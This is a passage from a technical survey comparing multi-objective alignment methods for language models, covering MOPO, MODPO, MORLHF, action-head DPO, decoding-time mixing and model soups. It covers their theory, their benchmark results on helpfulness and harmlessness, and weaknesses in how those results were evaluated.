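Win rates from a finite dataset may be too optimistic, so MOPO compares each floor with an estimate of how low the win rate could be if the responses came from a slightly different distribution. Suitable floors are also hard to choose, so the practical algorithm resets them every 500 steps to just under the level recently reached, using a factor of 0.9995. Over 10,000 steps, the floors could fall by about 1%. This stops an objective from getting much worse, but it no longer enforces a fixed standard chosen by the developer. The algorithm also updates the reference model every 500 steps, so the KL penalty does not tie the final model closely to the original one.

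### Results for MOPO

Agnihotri and colleagues tested five language models on Anthropic-HH and TL;DR, using existing reward models to score the responses. The scores below are averages over five runs, with helpfulness listed before harmlessness. PARM steers word choice during generation according to the user's weights.

| Model | MODPO | PARM | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.26 |
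| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.43, 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.51 |

MOPO beat the MODPO baseline on both objectives with all five models. Its lead over PARM was smaller, and with Mistral it fell slightly behind. The standard deviations were mostly between 0.02 and 0.05, so some of the gaps between MOPO and PARM could be noise.

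With humour as a third objective, Zephyr-7B trained with MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. PARM scored lower on helpfulness (0.31) and humour (0.17) but higher on harmlessness (0.23). The MODPO baseline scored 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08. With the smaller phi-1.5 model, PARM beat MOPO on all three objectives, but a MOPO variant that enforces the floors differently was slightly ahead of PARM.

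The MODPO figures may be unreliable. Agnihotri and colleagues list PPO settings for a reinforcement-learning step in MODPO, but Zhou and colleagues' method has no such step. The baseline may therefore be a form of MORLHF or a mixture of MORLHF and MODPO. The evaluation also used short outputs of 64 tokens (pieces of words) for the assistant task and 32 for summaries, and the moving reference model let MOPO change more than a fixed reference would. The results suggest that floors are workable, but they are poor evidence about how MOPO compares with MODPO.

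In another test, Agnihotri and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum response length for Zephyr-7B and aimed to maximise its helpfulness within that range. The mean length fell inside the range every time. Floors work well here because a developer can state a length limit directly but would have to search for the weight that produces it.

### Do weighted sums miss part of the front?

Critics often say that no choice of weights can reach certain points on the Pareto front. Agnihotri and colleagues support this with an artificial problem that also appears in the thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*. A model takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs another number $y$ in the same range. DPO on labels from a weighted reward missed much of the front, whereas maximising one reward while keeping the other above a minimum came close to it.

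The problem has two versions, and neither supports the general claim. In one version, the parts of the rewards that depend on the answer are $\sqrt{y}-y$ and $-y^2$. If only the first reward counts, the best answer is 0.25. At equal weights it is about 0.15, and it approaches 0 as the weight on the second reward grows. Changing the weights gradually therefore produces every sensible trade-off. The training labels came from a single weighting, so they represent only one of these trade-offs.

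The other version looks more troubling, but the problem disappears if a model may vary its answers. With $x=0$, the rewards are $y^2$ and $-\log(1+y)$. An answer of 0 scores 0 on both, an answer of 1 scores 1 and −0.69, and an answer of 0.5 scores 0.25 and −0.41. Whatever the weights, 0 or 1 is at least as good as any answer in between, so a weighted sum cannot find 0.5. But a model that answers 0 half the time and 1 the other half has average rewards of 0.5 and −0.35, which are both better than the rewards for always answering 0.5, so 0.5 is not on the front.

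This holds generally for models whose probabilities can take any values. Take two models and build a third that answers like the first with probability $\alpha$ and like the second otherwise. Its expected rewards are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_3}[r_k] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[r_k] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}[r_k] \quad\text{for every objective } k.$$

The set of attainable expected rewards is convex, because if two combinations are attainable, so is every combination on the straight line between them. Each point on the front of a convex set has the highest weighted sum for some weights, so in principle choosing the weights is enough to reach any point on the front. A KL penalty does not change this, because a mixture of two models has a penalty no larger than the average of theirs. MOPO relies on the same property. Its multipliers lead to the right solution because the underlying problem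 is concave.

Agnihotri and colleagues also prove that some multi-objective methods that merge or combine separately trained models cannot always reach the optimum. The proof does not apply to training a model directly on a weighted reward.

A real language model, however, has a fixed number of parameters, and may be able to imitate either of two models but not a mixture of them. The attainable set can then have dents, and *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* rightly notes that weighted sums can miss solutions there. RACO's theorem gives no reason to expect that RACO will find those solutions, because it also looks for points where the gradient of a weighted loss is zero. A developer can fill a dent by keeping both models and sending each request to one of them at random, but must then run two models.

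Imperfect optimisation is a more practical concern. The convexity argument assumes that training finds the best model for each weight vector. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, and the order in which it improves the objectives affects the final model. RACO's advantage at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 may well come from this. If so, the weighted sum is an adequate training goal, but a poor way to choose each update.

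The argument also concerns averages, which can be the wrong thing to measure when some responses are unacceptable. Suppose a model can answer a dangerous question in three ways. Full instructions score 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 10, and a careful partial answer scores 4 and 4. With any weights that sum to 1, the partial answer has a weighted score of 4, while at least one of the other two scores 5 or more. A model that gives full instructions half the time and refuses the other half averages 5 on both objectives, so it scores better than the partial answer even though half the people who ask receive full instructions.

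One remedy is to give the instructions a larger harmlessness penalty. If they scored −20 for harmlessness, then at a helpfulness weight of 0.7 their weighted score would be 1, compared with 3 for the refusal and 4 for the partial answer. But the gap between two learned rewards reflects how consistently people prefer one response to the other, which may have little to do with how much damage the less preferred response could do. The developer would therefore have to set the penalty separately.

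Whether a floor helps depends on what it applies to. MOPO's floors and Safe RLHF's limit both apply to an average over prompts and responses, so the mixture above could satisfy them. A floor for each prompt would need a separate multiplier for each prompt, which a single weight vector cannot provide. A per-prompt floor of 5 or lower would still allow the mixture on this question. To exclude the instructions completely, the rule has to apply to every response.

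## The case for choosing the weights after training

A developer who uses MODPO, MORLHF or RACO chooses the weights before training, so a user who wants a different balance needs a different model. Supporters of the fourth position prefer to keep the objectives separate in the trained system and combine them when someone uses it. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that developers usually have only a handful of objectives, but users might want an unlimited number of different balances. It is therefore practical to train one component per objective, but not one model per user.

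Choosing the weights after training also helps a developer who needs only one balance between objectives, because they can read the responses from one set of weights and then try another without retraining.

### How Multi-Action-Head DPO works

A language model writes one token at a time. Most of the network, the backbone, turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. An output layer then multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, keep one backbone but give each objective its own output layer, or action head. Training runs as follows:

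1. Fine-tune a model on good example responses. Freeze a copy of it as the reference model.
2. Copy the output layer once for each objective, and add small random changes to each copy to encourage the heads to specialise.
3. Collect a set of preference pairs for each objective.
4. In each batch, send every pair to the head for its objective, and compute an ordinary DPO loss from that head's probabilities.
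5. Average the losses for each objective, add the averages using training weights $\alpha_i$, and update the heads and the backbone together.

If $h$ is the hidden state, $W_i$ the matrix of head $i$, and $\mathcal{B}_i$ the pairs for objective $i$ in the batch, then

$$z_i = W_i^\top h, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}_i|}\sum_{\mathcal{B}_i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta, W_i),$$

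where $z_i$ are the head's logits and $\theta$ the backbone's parameters. Shen and colleagues used equal training weights and balanced batches.

To generate text, the user can select one head or mix the logits of several with a weight vector $w$, which need not match the training weights:

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_i w_i z_i\Big).$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens. The helpfulness head gives them logits of (2, 0), and the harmlessness head gives them (0, 1). The first token would have a probability of about 0.88 under the helpfulness head alone and 0.27 under the harmlessness head alone. Mixing the two heads equally gives logits of (1, 0.5) and probabilities of about 0.62 and 0.38. The tokens are equally likely when helpfulness has a weight of one third.

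Because the heads are linear, mixing their logits gives the same result as averaging their matrices into one output layer. A user who has chosen a balance can average the matrices once and then run an ordinary language model.

Each head learns only from its own pairs, so different objectives never push the same output layer in opposite directions. Gradients can still conflict in the backbone, which receives a weighted average of them all. Shen and colleagues expect this conflict to do less harm there, because the backbone can learn features that different heads use in different ways and does not have to produce a single compromise for every token.

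### Why mixing is principled

Suppose a developer has the best possible model for each objective, and all of them share a reference model and a value of $\beta$. By DPO's formula, each $\pi_k$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_k/\beta)$. Raising each model's probability for a whole response to the power $w_k$ and multiplying the results gives

$$\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\sum_k w_k}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)\Big) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r_w(x,y)\Big).$$

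The weights sum to one, so the reference model appears exactly once. The left side is a weighted geometric mean of the models, and the right side, after rescaling, is the optimal model for the weighted reward. Someone who has the single-objective models can therefore reach the optimum of MORLHF and MODPO without further training.

In the earlier example of a more helpful but more harmful response, the best helpfulness model has a log-ratio difference of 10 and the best harmlessness model has one of −20. The average of these differences at equal weights is −5, the same value MODPO's loss gave.

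If the models have different values of $\beta$, the mixture is optimal for a different balance than the user asked for. With $\beta=0.1$ for helpfulness and $\beta=0.2$ for harmlessness, mixing the models equally is equivalent to a weight of two thirds on helpfulness and one third on harmlessness.

The argument also depends on the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues consider two models, each trained on a different objective with no penalty. The first always gives response 1, which scores 1 on its own objective and −1 on the other. The second always gives response 2, which has the reverse scores. Response 3 scores 0.5 on both objectives and is the best choice at equal weights, while response 4 scores 0 on both. Neither model ever produces response 3 or 4, so no way of combining the models can identify which is the good compromise. With the penalty, each model keeps some probability on every response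 that the reference model might write, and those probabilities contain the information needed to tell responses 3 and 4 apart.

A mixture that is optimal for the weighted sum also has the weighted sum's faults. In the earlier case of a dangerous question, for instance, the weighted sum gives the careful partial answer a low score.

### Where the argument is only approximate

In practice, the single-objective models are not optimal. Shi and colleagues prove that if every response's log-probability is within $L$ of its optimal value, the mixture falls short of the best value of the penalised objective by at most $2e^{C}L$, where $C$ limits how far the reference model diverges from each single-objective model. With $C=5$ and $L=0.01$, the bound is about 3, so it is useful only when these models stay close to the reference.

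The proof also concerns whole responses, but a language model has to mix probabilities one token at a time. Suppose two models each begin with token A half the time and token B the other half. After A, the first continues with C 99% of the time and D 1% of the time, and the second does the reverse. After B, both always continue with E. The figures below give the probability of each full response under equal mixing.

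| Response | Whole-response mixing | Token-by-token mixing |
|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 8% | 25% |
| A, then D | 8% | 25% |
| B, then E | 83% | 50% |

Each response that starts with A is very unlikely under one of the two models, so the correct mixture nearly always starts with B. Token-by-token mixing starts with A half the time because the two models assign the same probabilities to the first token and differ only on later tokens. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may reduce quality.

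Multi-Action-Head DPO adds another approximation because its heads share a backbone trained on every objective. The helpfulness head therefore differs from a model trained on helpfulness alone, so the geometric-mean argument does not strictly apply. The training weights also shape the backbone, and changing the mixture later cannot undo their effect.

### What the heads achieved

Shen and colleagues tested their method in three areas. For school maths competition problems, they measured the accuracy of final answers and how engaging the explanations were. For general questions, they used reward models to measure helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. For Python tutoring, they simulated a student's next turn and scored it for accuracy and engagement. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for maths and tutoring, and Llama-3.1-8B for general questions.

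The scores below are averages over three runs without guided decoding. Pooled DPO trains an ordinary model on the pairs for all objectives together, and a DPO soup averages the parameters of separately trained models.

| Method | Mathematics: accuracy, engagement | Values: helpful, honest, truthful | Tutoring: accuracy, engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.711, 0.501 | 0.580, 0.304, 0.189 | 0.656, 0.322 |
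| Pooled DPO | 0.725, 0.716 | 0.604, 0.306, 0.201 | 0.704, 0.446 |
| DPO soup | 0.726, 0.735 | 0.613, 0.322, 0.215 | Not tested |
| MODPO | 0.728, 0.737 | 0.618, 0.348, 0.233 | 0.705, 0.360 |
| Heads, mixed equally | 0.725, 0.873 | 0.639, 0.369, 0.248 | 0.689, 0.451 |

The heads brought a large gain in mathematical engagement and smaller gains on all three human values. In tutoring, their accuracy was slightly lower than pooled DPO's and their engagement was almost the same.

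The engagement gain is real but probably smaller than the table suggests, because the Qwen model that judged engagement also labelled the training pairs. Three people judged solutions to 100 of the problems. By majority vote, they rated 64% of the base model's solutions and 87% of the mixed heads' solutions as engaging, compared with 46% and 85% for the Qwen judge on the same problems.

It is less clear whether the heads keep the objectives separate. In mathematics, the accuracy head scored 0.735 for accuracy and 0.867 for engagement, while the engagement head scored 0.727 and 0.884. The accuracy head had never trained on engagement labels, yet its engagement score was far above the base model's. So the shared backbone probably produced most of the improvement, and choosing between the heads changes little.

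On the general questions, the equal mixture beat each single head on all three values. Averaging more likely helped by reducing errors that differ partly between heads than by moving the mixture further from the reference model. If the helpfulness head were optimal, a mixture could be more helpful only by moving further. The three values tend to go together, with a correlation of 0.72 between helpfulness and honesty, so this was a mild test of how the mixture handles conflict between them.

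For a harder test, Shen and colleagues trained on 7,500 pairs in which helpfulness and honesty favour different responses. The helpfulness head scored 0.620 on helpfulness and 0.350 on honesty, and the honesty head scored 0.605 and 0.360. Each head was now the best on its own objective, though by a small margin. MODPO scored slightly lower, at 0.613 and 0.339. Pooled DPO fell to 0.340 and 0.073, well below the base model. Contradictory labels alone should not cause such a drop, because they cancel in the DPO loss and leave the model near the reference. Something else probably went wrong in that run.

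Shen and colleagues also trained one model with five heads covering mathematics and human values. It beat its base model on all five measures, but mathematical engagement rose from 0.501 to 0.859 and helpfulness only from 0.647 to 0.653. This shows that five objectives can share a backbone without an obvious loss of performance, although the test included no competing method.

### Separating the heads from guided decoding

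Shen and colleagues combined the heads with guided decoding, which changes how a model generates text without changing its parameters. The model writes five candidates for the next step of a response, such as the next paragraph of a solution. A process reward model, which scores partly written responses, rates the candidates, and the program keeps the highest-rated one before moving to the next step. For mathematical accuracy, the strongest version of the reward model learned to predict both the quality of a step and whether the final answer would be correct.

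Tests with and without each component show what it contributes in mathematics:

| Version | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.711 | 0.501 |
| Heads only | 0.725 | 0.873 |
| Accuracy guidance only | 0.799 | 0.455 |
| Heads and accuracy guidance | 0.800 | 0.855 |

Nearly all the extra accuracy comes from guided decoding, and the extra engagement comes from the heads. Shen and colleagues conclude that guided decoding works best where a program can check the result, and that training works best for subjective qualities.

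The engagement results complicate this conclusion. The highest engagement score, 0.906, came from combining the heads with engagement guidance during decoding and a prompt that asked for engaging explanations. The same prompt and guidance scored 0.903 without the heads, so they were enough for an engaging response and the heads added almost nothing. With an ordinary prompt, adding engagement guidance to the heads lowered the score from 0.873 to 0.681.

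On the general questions, both components helped. Helpfulness was 0.639 with the heads alone, 0.671 with helpfulness guidance alone and 0.717 with both. However, the same reward models seem to have both guided and graded the text, which would inflate the scores for guided decoding.

The tutoring results are inconsistent. Accuracy for the heads with accuracy guidance is 0.716 in the main results but 0.666 in the detailed results. The heads alone reach 0.689, so guidance improves accuracy only if the 0.716 figure is correct.

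### Mixing separately trained models

Shi and colleagues apply the geometric mean more directly in multi-objective decoding (MOD). The developer trains a complete model for each objective, using PPO or DPO. At each position, MOD multiplies each model's logits by the user's weight for that objective, adds the results, and picks the token with the highest total. The models can differ in size as long as they divide text into the same tokens, but they all have to run at once.

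Shi and colleagues compared MOD with rewarded soups, which average the parameters of models trained by reinforcement learning on different rewards. With LLaMA2-7B and equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher. On summaries, MOD generally had a better Pareto front than rewarded soups, and it also beat MORLHF. It lagged behind MORLHF when balancing harmlessness against humour, and fell slightly short of MODPO on BeaverTails. Shi and colleagues could not measure the KL divergence of MOD's output, so these comparisons do not show whether MOD moved further from the reference model than the other methods did.

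Another experiment mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models for safety and general quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the mixture scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone, and also did better on reasoning and mathematics. With roughly equal weights, its coding score fell to 22.0, lower than any of the three models scored alone. The geometric-mean argument does not apply here because the three models do not share a reference model.

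Weights can also be negative if they still sum to one. Starting from a model trained for helpfulness, Shi and colleagues used weights of 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness. The helpfulness score barely changed, from 7.28 to 7.45, but the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −11.96. Anyone with access to the separate models can therefore build a more harmful model than any of them, so a developer who lets users choose the balance has to limit the weights they can enter.

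### Model soups and VC-Soup

A model soup combines parameters instead of logits. If $\theta_i$ are the parameters of the model for objective $i$, the merged model has parameters $\sum_i w_i\theta_i$. A rewarded soup needs a reward model for each objective, whereas a DPO soup needs only preference pairs. In both cases, the models must have the same architecture and starting point. The merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the original models.

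Soups lack the guarantee that the geometric mean has. The self-attention layers of a language model use the product of two learned matrices. If each matrix were a single number, a model with 2 and 3 would have the same product, 6, as a model with −2 and −3. The two models would behave identically, but averaging their parameters would give 0 and 0, and the layer would stop working. Shi and colleagues use such a sign reversal to show that averaging can fail, and prove that the optimal model sometimes lies outside the set of possible averages.

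Models fine-tuned from the same starting point are unlikely to differ so drastically. If each fine-tuning run changes the parameters only a little, the logits change almost in proportion, and averaging the parameters gives nearly the same result as averaging the logits. Soups should therefore work best when the models' parameters stay close together. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly show in *VC-Soup* that the extra loss from merging two models is at most proportional to the squared distance between their parameters.

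Their method, VC-Soup, tries to reduce this distance by removing conflicting training data. The developer first trains a reward model for each objective and scores both responses in every pair. After bringing the rewards to a common scale, let $g_j$ be the winner's score minus the loser's on objective $j$. The consistency of the pair is

$$\text{VC} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j^2}}.$$

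A pair with gaps of 2 and 1 has a consistency of 0.95, while gaps of 2 and −1 give 0.32. The developer discards pairs below a threshold, trains one DPO model per objective on the rest, and merges the models using many different weights. The developer then uses a small validation set to find the merged models that no other dominates.

Xu and colleagues tested the two components separately on Anthropic-HH, using LLaMA2-7B and a threshold of 0.7:

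| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, all pairs | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmlessness model, all pairs | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Soup of these two | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness model, filtered pairs | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmlessness model, filtered pairs | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| VC-Soup | 2.20 | 0.57 |

The filter alone raised the helpfulness model's harmlessness by almost 2.7 points and lowered its helpfulness by less than 0.3. Merging the two filtered models then gave better results than the ordinary soup on both objectives.

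The filter also removes much of the difference between the models. Their helpfulness scores are less than 1 point apart with the filter, compared with 4 points without it. For two objectives, a threshold of 0.71 keeps only pairs in which the winner is at least as good on both. This is nearly the rule that Agnihotri and colleagues used as a baseline, and it has the same drawback, because the model trains on few pairs in which the objectives conflict. Xu and colleagues also found that stricter thresholds produce a better but shorter front, so users have fewer compromises to choose from.

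With honesty as a third objective, VC-Soup scored 2.62 for helpfulness, 0.11 for harmlessness and 4.44 for honesty. The ordinary soup scored 1.28, −1.38 and 0.68. DPO loss weighting scored higher than VC-Soup for harmlessness, at 0.46, but lower for helpfulness and honesty.

### Conditioned models trained offline

A developer can train one model to follow instructions about how to balance the objectives, which avoids having to combine anything when the model is used. In *Controllable Preference Optimization*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) put tags before the prompt to request a score from 1 to 5 on particular objectives. They first fine-tune the model on responses tagged with their scores, so that it learns what each score looks like. Then they apply DPO to pairs of responses where the preferred one depends on the tags.

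To choose the winner, Guo and colleagues calculate a total for each response. An objective with a tag contributes a penalty for missing the requested score, and an objective without one contributes the response's own score. Suppose response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, B scores 3 and 4, and both objectives have a weight of 0.5. If the tag requests a helpfulness of 5, A wins with a total of 1.5 to B's 1. If it requests 3, B wins with 2 to A's 0.5. The tags therefore set target levels, unlike a weight vector, and the training data must include a numerical score for every objective that counts towards the total. They took most of these scores from UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, and built a new dataset of 3,000 harmful requests.

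Their main result for Mistral-7B combines the best score from each of three settings. The individual settings look much less impressive:

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 |
| Helpfulness tag | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 |
| Honesty tag | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 |
| Harmlessness tag | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 |
| Reported combination | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 |

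The combination describes the model fairly only if someone knows which tag suits each request. Choosing the tag is easy when every test prompt is meant to elicit harmful text, but harder in ordinary use. The honesty tag does slightly better than DPO on all three measures, so some of the improvement does not depend on changing tags.

*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), first presented as *HyperDPO*, uses a weight vector instead of target scores. Each training step draws a random weight vector, gives it to the model, and minimises the weighted sum of the DPO losses. The method therefore has the same optimum as DPO loss weighting, not MODPO. Small networks convert the vector into a mask, which scales a learned prefix of eight artificial tokens in front of the prompt. The model can therefore receive any weights, including those not used in training. MO-ODPO also samples its weights, but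 it writes them as text and generates new responses.

Ren and colleagues also show that a user can change the strength of the KL penalty after training. The DPO loss depends only on $\beta$ times the log-ratio, so doubling $\beta$ halves the log-ratio that minimises it. A user can therefore move from $\beta=0.1$ to 0.2 by averaging the trained model's log-probabilities with the reference model's. For language models, this is again exact only for whole responses. An extension that allows a separate $\beta$ for each objective has so far had only preliminary tests, on a search-ranking task.

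In tests with Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with two objectives, HyperDPO covered a larger area of trade-offs than a DPO soup (a hypervolume of 0.169 against 0.143). DPO loss weighting also scored 0.169, but it needed a separate model for each weight vector. Ren and colleagues calculated these scores from how well the models predicted preference labels, so the scores do not measure differences in the models' own responses.

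### Data and components compared

| Method | Trained components | Combined at use | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Action-Head DPO | One backbone, one output layer per objective | Logits | Preference pairs for each objective |
| Decoding-time mixing | One model per objective | Logits | Pairs for DPO or reward models for PPO |
| Rewarded soup | One model per objective | Parameters | A reward model for each objective |
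| DPO soup | One model per objective | Parameters | Preference pairs for each objective |
| VC-Soup | One reward model and one language model per objective | Parameters | Preference pairs for each objective |
| Controllable Preference Optimization | One conditioned model | Nothing; tags set target scores | Numerical scores for each response |
| HyperDPO | One conditioned model | Nothing; weights control a prefix | Preference pairs for each objective |

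Adding an objective is easiest with ordinary soups and decoding-time mixing, because the developer trains one new model and keeps the others. With VC-Soup, a new objective changes which pairs count as consistent, so the existing models need retraining. With a conditioned model, the developer must train the model to respond to the new input. With Multi-Action-Head DPO, the developer could freeze the backbone and train only a new head, but that head would have to work with features learned for the old objectives. Training the backbone as well would change the behaviour of every existing head.

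## Whether the two routes reach equally good trade-offs

MODPO and MORLHF have the same optimum if data is unlimited, people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and the models can represent whatever they need to. In practice none of these conditions holds exactly, so the two routes can produce different models, and which one does better depends on which condition fails.

### Models that cannot represent the optimum

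In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare DPO with RLHF on a single reward. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so any difference comes from what the models can represent. They measure quality as the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
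| Language model cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

RLHF has the advantage when only the language model is limited, because its second stage searches directly for the available model with the highest penalised reward. DPO instead selects the model that best predicts the labels, which may be a different model. Online DPO trains on new samples, but Shi, Song and colleagues construct a case in which it does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling rule designed to bring its loss close to RLHF's objective. If the language model and the reward model are both limited but can express exactly the same preferences, DPO and RLHF perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

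An invented example extends this to two objectives. Half the prompts are ordinary and half are dangerous. The model can answer in full or refuse, and the reference model does each half the time. The full answer scores 2 higher than the refusal on helpfulness for both kinds of prompt. On harmlessness, it scores the same as the refusal on ordinary prompts and 6 lower on dangerous ones. The objectives have equal weights, $\beta$ is 0.1, and MODPO trains on the helpfulness labels. Each cell gives the log-ratio difference for ordinary prompts and then for dangerous ones, with positive numbers favouring the full answer.

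| Limitation | MORLHF | MODPO | DPO loss weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +10, −20 | +10, −20 | +8.0, −2.3 |
| Language model cannot tell the prompts apart | −5, −5 | +5.8, +5.8 | +2.7, +2.7 |
| Harmlessness reward model cannot tell them apart | +4.5, +4.5 | +4.5, +4.5 | +8.0, −2.3 |

In the second row, the language model must treat all prompts alike. The weighted reward favours the full answer by 1 on ordinary prompts and refusal by 2 on dangerous ones, so refusing everything is the better compromise, and MORLHF produces a model that does this. The MODPO model gives the full answer more than 99% of the time. On a dangerous prompt, MODPO's margin pushes the predicted probability that annotators will find the full answer more helpful close to 100%, but only 88% of them do. The gradient towards refusal comes from this difference of 12 percentage points and would be no larger if the answer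 were ten times as harmful. Training stops where the gradient from ordinary prompts cancels it.

The third row shows the opposite weakness. The reward model learns the same harmlessness gap, about −1.1, for both kinds of prompt, and both MORLHF and MODPO then answer the dangerous ones. Single-objective DPO avoids this problem because it has no separate reward model, but MODPO has one for every objective except the labelled one, so it loses most of DPO's advantage, and more as objectives are added. DPO loss weighting, which needs only labels, still tends to refuse the dangerous prompts.

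Reward models can be much smaller than the language models they are used to train. Shi, Song and colleagues mention a 6-billion-parameter reward model used with a 175-billion-parameter language model. An implicit margin reward model avoids this mismatch because it is a language model of the same size.

The second row is an extreme case, because a current language model can distinguish most dangerous prompts from ordinary ones. Conditioned models are more likely to reach their limits, because one set of parameters has to represent the optimum for every weight vector. On this theory, reinforcement learning should have an advantage with these models.

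### Limited data

Even when both models are flexible enough, they may need different amounts of data. Shi, Song and colleagues study a reward that depends on only $k$ of a response's $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$. A reward model that is allowed to use only $k$ features has an error of at most order $k\log d/n$, up to further logarithmic factors. DPO does worse because a reward with a simple structure can lose that structure when it is expressed through a language model's probabilities.

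With 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, and 10,000 pairs, the rates are 0.1 for DPO and 0.007 for RLHF, ignoring constants. RLHF's advantage depends on how the developer fits the reward model. Choosing the best 10 features out of 1,000 exactly is rarely practical. The usual substitute is a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which has a guaranteed rate of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or 0.08 in this example, hardly better than DPO's. Ordinary neural reward models use neither method, so the result shows only that RLHF can need less data.

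MODPO can keep some of this advantage. For instance, a margin for response length needs no preference data. This suggests using the simplest objectives for the margin and keeping the preference labels for an objective that is hard to describe.

The data may also leave out some responses. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) illustrates this coverage problem with another three-response example.

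### Preferences that do not follow Bradley-Terry

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce these choices. If the three comparisons are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, and both DPO and RLHF leave the responses' probabilities unchanged. Both methods have the same error because they fit the same preference model to the same labels, as MORLHF and MODPO do for the labelled objective.

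*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that such errors hurt DPO more. It argues that if the model is misspecified by an amount $\gamma$, DPO's bias is of order $\gamma$ or more, while RLHF's is of order $\gamma^2$ or less, provided the reward model is large enough. With $\gamma = 0.08$, these are 0.08 and about 0.006. The claim is hard to reconcile with the proof in *RLHF and IIA* that DPO gives the same model as fitting a reward and then optimising against it. If the two methods give the same model, a wrong preference model alone cannot cause a gap between them, so any gap must come from another restriction, such as a limited language model. *The Deterministic Horizon* also says that its result does not make RLHF better in general, and that when $\gamma$ is below about 0.02, limited data or noise in training may matter more.

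### How the direct comparisons were designed

Theory therefore doesn't establish which route reaches better trade-offs, so the comparison depends on experiments. Developers of DPO variants ran most of these. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, since it proposes an improvement to MORLHF and uses DPO as a baseline.

| Comparison | Language models | Reinforcement learning | Weight vectors | Source of scores |
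|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, safety | Alpaca-7B | PPO | 6 | Reward models that produced the labels; GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Zhou and colleagues, question answering | LLaMA-7B | PPO | 4 for two objectives, 10 for three | MORLHF's training rewards |
| Gupta and colleagues | PaLM 2 XS and XXS | REINFORCE | 11 | Training rewards; Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| Shen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | PPO | 1 | Reward models for the three objectives |
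| Liu, Xu and colleagues, general ability | Qwen-2.5-7B | PPO | 1 | GPT-4o |

The last column matters because, when a training reward model is also the judge, the scores favour whichever method exploits it best.

### MODPO against MORLHF on safety

In the synthetic test, Zhou and colleagues used two published reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, to relabel 10,000 BeaverTails pairs. They trained models with both methods on the new labels and scored the results with the same two reward models. MORLHF had to learn its own reward models from the labels, so neither method used the scoring models directly in training.

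With $\beta = 0.1$, MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's, and the two methods diverged about equally from the reference model for a given reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, MODPO had a clearer lead but also a slightly higher KL divergence than MORLHF. The models in this second setting still stayed fairly close to the reference. Zhou and colleagues matched MODPO's average divergence with a baseline that picks the best of 64 sampled responses, which has a divergence of about 3.

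MODPO usually did better on helpfulness, and MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy for reinforcement learning because a model can achieve it by refusing, so there is little to discover through trial and error. Another possible explanation is that MODPO learned helpfulness directly from labels but harmlessness only through the margin. However, Zhou and colleagues got similar fronts when they swapped the two objectives, which counts against this explanation.

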